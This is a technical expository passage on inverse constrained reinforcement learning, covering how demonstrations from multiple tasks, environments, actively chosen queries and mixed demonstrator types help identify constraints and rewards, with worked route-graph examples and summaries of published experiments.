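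$$K(F_\pi)\le K(F)+a'+b',$$

with constants that don't depend on the size of the environment. Forbidding everything else is therefore always close to the simplest explanation. In a building with a thousand rooms, a penalty on the number of forbidden rooms makes $F_\pi$ extremely expensive, but "every room off this path" is a short description. Two natural measures of simplicity thus disagree about the same constraint.

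The consequences are milder than they are for rewards. A robot that adopts $F_\pi$ will be far too cautious, but it will not pursue the opposite of what the expert wants. The known reward also rules out some explanations. If the traveller plans perfectly and takes S–d–G, something must block the two better routes.

That conclusion no longer follows if the planner is also unknown. A traveller who takes S–d–G out of habit, with nothing forbidden, behaves exactly the same, and knowing the travel costs does not rule out habit.

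## Demonstrations that narrow the set of explanations

A demonstration of a different task can rule out some of the explanations that fit the same behaviour, whereas a prior only ranks them. Suppose the traveller in the route graph, who takes S–d–G on every trip to G, also goes straight from S to z for an errand. Junction z must be allowed, which eliminates the six forbidden sets that contain it. The route S–z–y–G still costs less than S–d–G, so something on it must be forbidden, and y is the only candidate left.

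Four of the ten sets remain: {y}, {x, y}, {y, w} and {x, y, w}. All four contain y, so junction y is now guaranteed unsafe, although the errand did not involve it. Junctions x and w remain undecided, since each is in two of the four sets. The conclusion about y depends on both trips and on the same rule applying to both.

### One constraint for several tasks

In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks. Kim and colleagues explain why demonstrations of a single task tend to produce constraints that are too strict. Their method searches for a constraint that a reward-seeking agent violates more than the expert does. An agent with an entropy bonus visits each state it can reach at least some of the time, so this objective favours forbidding every state that the expert never entered.

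With $K$ tasks, the learner uses a different reward $r_k$ and multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each task but a single cost function $c$:

$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)-J(\pi_k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big].$$

If an expert passes through a state on any of the tasks, forbidding that state now counts against the constraint. The algorithm also excludes any cost under which an expert exceeds the budget.

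In practice, Kim and colleagues label the agents' states 1 and the experts' states −1, and fit the constraint to these labels by least squares. In the route graph, a noisy agent with $\beta=1$ and no constraint passes through z on 24% of its trips to G. If S–d–G is the only demonstration, the best fit gives x, y, z and w the maximum score of 1. Adding the errand to z, with equal numbers of trips for each task, lowers the score of z to $(1.24-1)/(1.24+1)=0.11$. The scores of x, y and w do not change, because the expert does not visit them in either task. Adding tasks therefore removes an unnecessary ban only if some expert's route passes through the banned state.

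Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Each of ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting points on the left. The robot could walk through the walls, but the true constraint counted each step inside a wall as one violation. With data from all ten tasks, the learner matched the experts' reward and violations after one round of training, and after further rounds it approximately recovered the walls.

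A network trained on one task inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs or taking the maximum also failed. The learner has to pool the demonstrations before it infers the constraint, because a network trained on one task marks places as forbidden that only the other tasks show to be safe.

Restricting the family of possible constraints can make a second task unnecessary. In two tests with a single task, Kim and colleagues limited the learner to linear constraints on the robot's position or speed. After ten rounds, the error in the inferred constraint was 0.000 for position and 0.006 for speed. Their adaptation of the method by Chou and colleagues had errors of 0.311 and 0.246. The adaptation searched over policies and fitted the constraint by regression, whereas the original used sampling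 and an integer program, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

### How many tasks identify a budgeted constraint

A second task can also distinguish between possible budget constraints. In the earlier three-action example, two separate caps and one joint cap give the same policy under the first set of rewards but different policies under the second, so observing the expert under both shows which constraint it follows.

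If the learner knows there is only one constraint, it can calculate the cost from the expert's two policies, $[0.4, 0.3, 0.3]$ and $[0.40, 0.53, 0.07]$. Both use the whole budget, so they have the same average cost. They differ only in that the latter shifts 0.23 of the probability from the third action to the second, so those two actions must cost the same. The cost is then $[0,1,1]$, up to scale and an added constant.

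Kim and colleagues state a general version of this argument. If each expert uses its whole budget, the experts' occupancy measures all lie on the boundary between permitted and forbidden policies, and enough of these measures determine that boundary. Their lemma requires one expert per state-action pair, so a grid with 100 cells and four actions would need 400 experts.

The lemma's conclusion that the cost is then unique up to scaling is slightly too strong. Every occupancy measure adds up to 1, so the lemma's equations still hold if we add the same number to every cost. With discounting, they also hold if we add a shaping term. The lemma also requires only that no expert's occupancy measure is a mixture of the others, which does not guarantee that each one adds new information. For example, no corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but any three corners already determine the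 square's plane.

Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious, because a learner needs to know the constraint only where the rewards of future tasks would lead it. They prove that if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a limited number of them is enough to keep average violations low on new tasks. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it can hold even if the agent fails badly on a task that arises once in a thousand times.

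### The same reward in two environments

Observing experts in different environments can also identify a reward. Suppose two noisy experts share a reward but have different discount factors or different dynamics. Each expert's policy gives the reward in terms of that expert's unknown value function, and the two expressions must agree:

$$\tfrac1\beta\ln\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')]\;=\;\tfrac1\beta\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')].$$

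With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. One unknown always remains free, because the reward can still change by a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough that no other unknown remains free.

Their condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix. With $P_a^i$ for the transition matrix of action $a$ in environment $i$, two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

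$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1 .$$

For the two-room robot, the actions are going to A and going to B. If one robot has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.1 & 0\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.9 & 1\\ 1 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.9\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

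The top and bottom rows have the same sum as the middle two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, which gives the required rank of $2\times2-1=3$. If both robots had a discount factor of 0.5, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half and the rank would be only 2.

In room A, a noisy robot with a discount factor of 0.9 stays 18% of the time under the original reward and 75% of the time under the shaped one. With a discount factor of 0.5, it behaves the same under both rewards.

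When only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues give a simpler test. Each other action's transition matrix is subtracted from the first action's, and the differences are stacked into one matrix, which must have rank $n-1$. This means roughly that the agent's choices have a sufficiently varied effect on where it goes next.

The estimate can be inaccurate even when the demonstrations pass the test. Cao and colleagues point out that some of these systems of equations greatly amplify errors in the estimated policies. For the two-room robot, solving for the reward means dividing by the difference between the discount factors. If they were 0.5 and 0.51 instead of 0.5 and 0.9, the same error in the data would have about 40 times the effect. The rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated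 dynamics.

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered however many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions. Suppose the delivery robot's reward includes a bonus for sunny days. The robot cannot influence the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and never affects its choices. Failing to recover the bonus does no harm until the robot has to choose whether to work in a sunnier city.

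### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can choose the environment may need very few. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches a perfect optimiser in environments of the learner's choice. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and treat rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant as the same. If the learner can set the transitions freely, it can find everything else as follows:

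1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, which state to stay in. Keep the preferred states and repeat until one remains, which is the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise.
3. Adjust $\alpha$ separately for each state, halving the range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent. The state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is then $1-\alpha$.

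One environment can test all the pairs or all the gambles at once. With 1,000 states, it takes about ten environments to find the best state and about ten to find the worst. Seven more are enough to measure every reward to within 1%.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed list of environments. A greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. They tested it on 10-by-10 grids where the learner could only add walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best single-environment method left an error of more than 5 in some cell's reward, which is too large to show that the main reward is ten times the others. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the approach further, with the goal of generalising to new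 tasks.

The same idea applies to forbidden sets. Suppose we can ask the traveller for particular trips, and it tells us when the rule makes one impossible:

| Requested trip | Sets left if the traveller goes | Sets left if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| S to G again | 10 | – |
| S to w | 5 | 5 |
| S to z, or S to x | 4 | 6 |
| S to y | – | 10 |

Asking for a trip to w is the best first request because it eliminates five sets whatever happens. Asking for a trip to y, the junction most suspected of being forbidden, eliminates none, because all ten sets rule out that trip, either by forbidding y or by forbidding both ways of reaching it. Ordinary demonstrations include only trips the expert could make, so they would leave out the right-hand column.

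### Active constraint learning

In continuous spaces, nobody can list the possible constraints and compare requests this way. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use a Gaussian process to decide where to ask for the next demonstration. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the demonstrations, as Chou, Wang and Berenson did in 2022.
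2. Draw several possible constraints from the process.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the process is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the expert's shortest path is likely to press against the real boundary there.
5. Record the expert's path and add it to the data.

Step 4 produces two start–goal pairs for each point because the best positions depend on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards, which is unknown to the learner.

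Qiu and colleagues compared the method with one that picks starts and goals at random. They measured how often each misjudged whether a randomly chosen point was safe:

| System and constraint | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadrotor | 0.81% | 5.77% |

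Most of the random method's errors on the unicycle were near the edges of the obstacles, where the active method gathers its evidence. The team also tested the active method on a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on hardware, and reported better results than with random choice. They gave no error rates for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

In these experiments, the expert minimises a known measure of path length, so it is easy to predict which starts and goals will put an obstacle in its way. The requests can also be risky, because the method required only a 55% probability that a requested start or goal was safe, and in one case only 30%. A human expert would need to be able to refuse such requests.

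### Sampling error and equivalence classes

Some queries only reduce sampling error. For example, more trips from S to G by a noisy traveller do this for w. Other queries rule out explanations that no amount of the current kind of data could eliminate. A single errand to z, for instance, can distinguish {y} from {x, z}.

In 2024, Yue and colleagues proposed two exploration strategies that reduce sampling error, making the estimate of the feasible set more accurate with fewer samples. One directs the learner to places where its cost estimates could be most wrong, and the other keeps it close to policies that might still be optimal. Neither strategy shrinks the true feasible set, because the environment and the expert's task stay the same.

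Qiu and colleagues' method changes the start and goal, so it can shrink the feasible set. It still relies on the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption to fill in places that no path touches.

### Demonstrators who follow different rules

Pooling demonstrations is reliable only if the demonstrators obey the same constraint. Suppose trucks may not enter the old town, which consists of x and z, while cars may go anywhere. A truck takes S–d–G, and a car drives from S to z. A learner that pools these trips will conclude that y is guaranteed unsafe, although neither vehicle is forbidden to use it, and that z is safe, although trucks may not go there. Both drivers acted optimally, and the mistake would be detectable only if the car also took S–x–y–G, because then no single forbidden set would fit all the trips.

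To handle such mixtures, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, infer a separate constraint for each type of expert without knowing which type produced which trajectory. Their 2023 method repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how often each type visits each state-action pair, and assign every trajectory to the type that makes it most likely.
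2. Infer a constraint for each type from the trajectories assigned to it.
3. Train a policy for each type under its constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types.

Assigning whole trajectories matters because a truck and a car may drive identically for much of a trip. The method assumes that no two types have the same policy and that, before any data is seen, all types are equally likely. It also attributes differences between types to their constraints, so if two drivers obey the same rule but one prefers quiet streets, it may infer a rule against busy ones. Shah and colleagues instead assume that all experts share a constraint and differ in their preferences, and unlabelled trajectories may fit both accounts.

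Qiao and colleagues argue that the types are identifiable because each policy has its own occupancy measure. This holds once the learner knows which trajectories belong together, but it does not show that a mixture can be separated in only one way. If half of all trips to G go through d and half through w, there could be two types of traveller, one always going through d and the other always through w, or a single type that chooses between them at random.

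They tested the method on simulated robots with two types that move in opposite directions and have opposite limits. The half-cheetah, for example, has one type that must not go behind −3 and another that must not go beyond 3. The table gives the share of runs in which each type broke its limit:

| Robot | One constraint for everyone | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
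| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

The single-constraint method is the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. Separate constraints clearly help, but types that move in opposite directions are about the easiest to tell apart. In a harder preliminary test on motorway data, one type of car kept at least 20 m from other vehicles and the other at least 40 m. The learned policy for the second type mostly kept to its limit.

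### What requires other evidence

Even if the traveller always obeys one rule and we can request any trip from S, we can't always identify the rule. Suppose the true forbidden set is {x, z}. The traveller will decline trips to x and z, and also to y, because it can't reach y without passing through one of them. No trip from S can therefore distinguish {x, z} from {x, y, z}. The difference would matter if the city built a road directly from S to y.

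A labelled violation is a recorded or simulated trip that someone has marked as breaking the rule. Its value depends on how precise the label is. Marking the whole route S–x–y–G as a violation eliminates none of the ten sets, because they all forbid it already, but marking y itself as the violation eliminates the two sets that leave y open. Qiu and colleagues note that some earlier active methods need examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. This is a serious drawback for robots that could hurt someone, though labelling simulated trips avoids that danger.

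Corrections, where a person takes over from the robot, also show roughly where the problem lies. If the person lets the robot enter x but stops it on the way to y, x is allowed and y is probably forbidden. If the person stops it before x, x itself may be forbidden, or it may be allowed but lead only to y. A supervisor who intervenes early therefore gives less precise information than one who waits.

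The most direct option is to ask the expert. Amin and Singh cite earlier work in which the learner asks what the agent would do in a chosen state, or whether a reward exceeds a given amount. To learn a constraint, the learner could ask whether a particular place is forbidden. Asking this about each of the four unvisited junctions would fully identify the traveller's forbidden set, including whether y is forbidden when x and z are.

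People who forget to mention a rule can often still answer a question about a specific case, but their answer depends on the wording. If we ask a driver whether a car may be 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s, she might say no because her own car could not stop in time. Her answer then depends on her brakes as well as the rule. To learn the rule alone, we would have to ask whether the car may touch the wall.
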